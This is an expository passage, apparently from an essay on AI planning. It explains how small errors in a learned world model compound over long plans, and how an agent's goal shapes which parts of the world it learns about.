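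Small errors in a learned model add up over a long plan. If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a six-step plan works 94% of the time. The 44-step plan for twenty packages works 64% of the time, and a 500-step plan works less than 1% of the time. An agent can recover by planning again, as in Wumpus, unless an error has led it into a dead end. A poor model therefore does the most harm when a goal needs a long plan or irreversible actions. One could count this as part of the goal's difficulty, because a specialist with the same model would have the same trouble.

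A learned model adds a problem that classical planning doesn't have. The agent's goal can influence what it knows, because it explores where it expects to find something useful. An agent that has spent a year delivering packages to C by truck will have a very good model of the road to C and may have no information about the road to D. If its goal changes to a delivery at D, its planner will accept the new goal at once but may plan badly for it. A planning experiment can isolate the effect of not knowing the world from the effect of not knowing the goal, but the two are no longer separate when the agent's goal has shaped its model.

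Arbital's answer would be that much knowledge is useful for nearly every goal, so agents with different goals would learn much the same physics, economics and engineering. That is plausible for general knowledge and less so for details. An agent that has had a strange goal from the beginning explores with that goal in mind and learns the details it needs, but an agent that receives a new goal late is at a disadvantage. DeepCubeAg avoided this problem because it trained on random goals from the whole puzzle, had the exact rules of the cube, and could practise as often as needed. An agent in the physical world would spend time and energy on that practice and make mistakes along the way.
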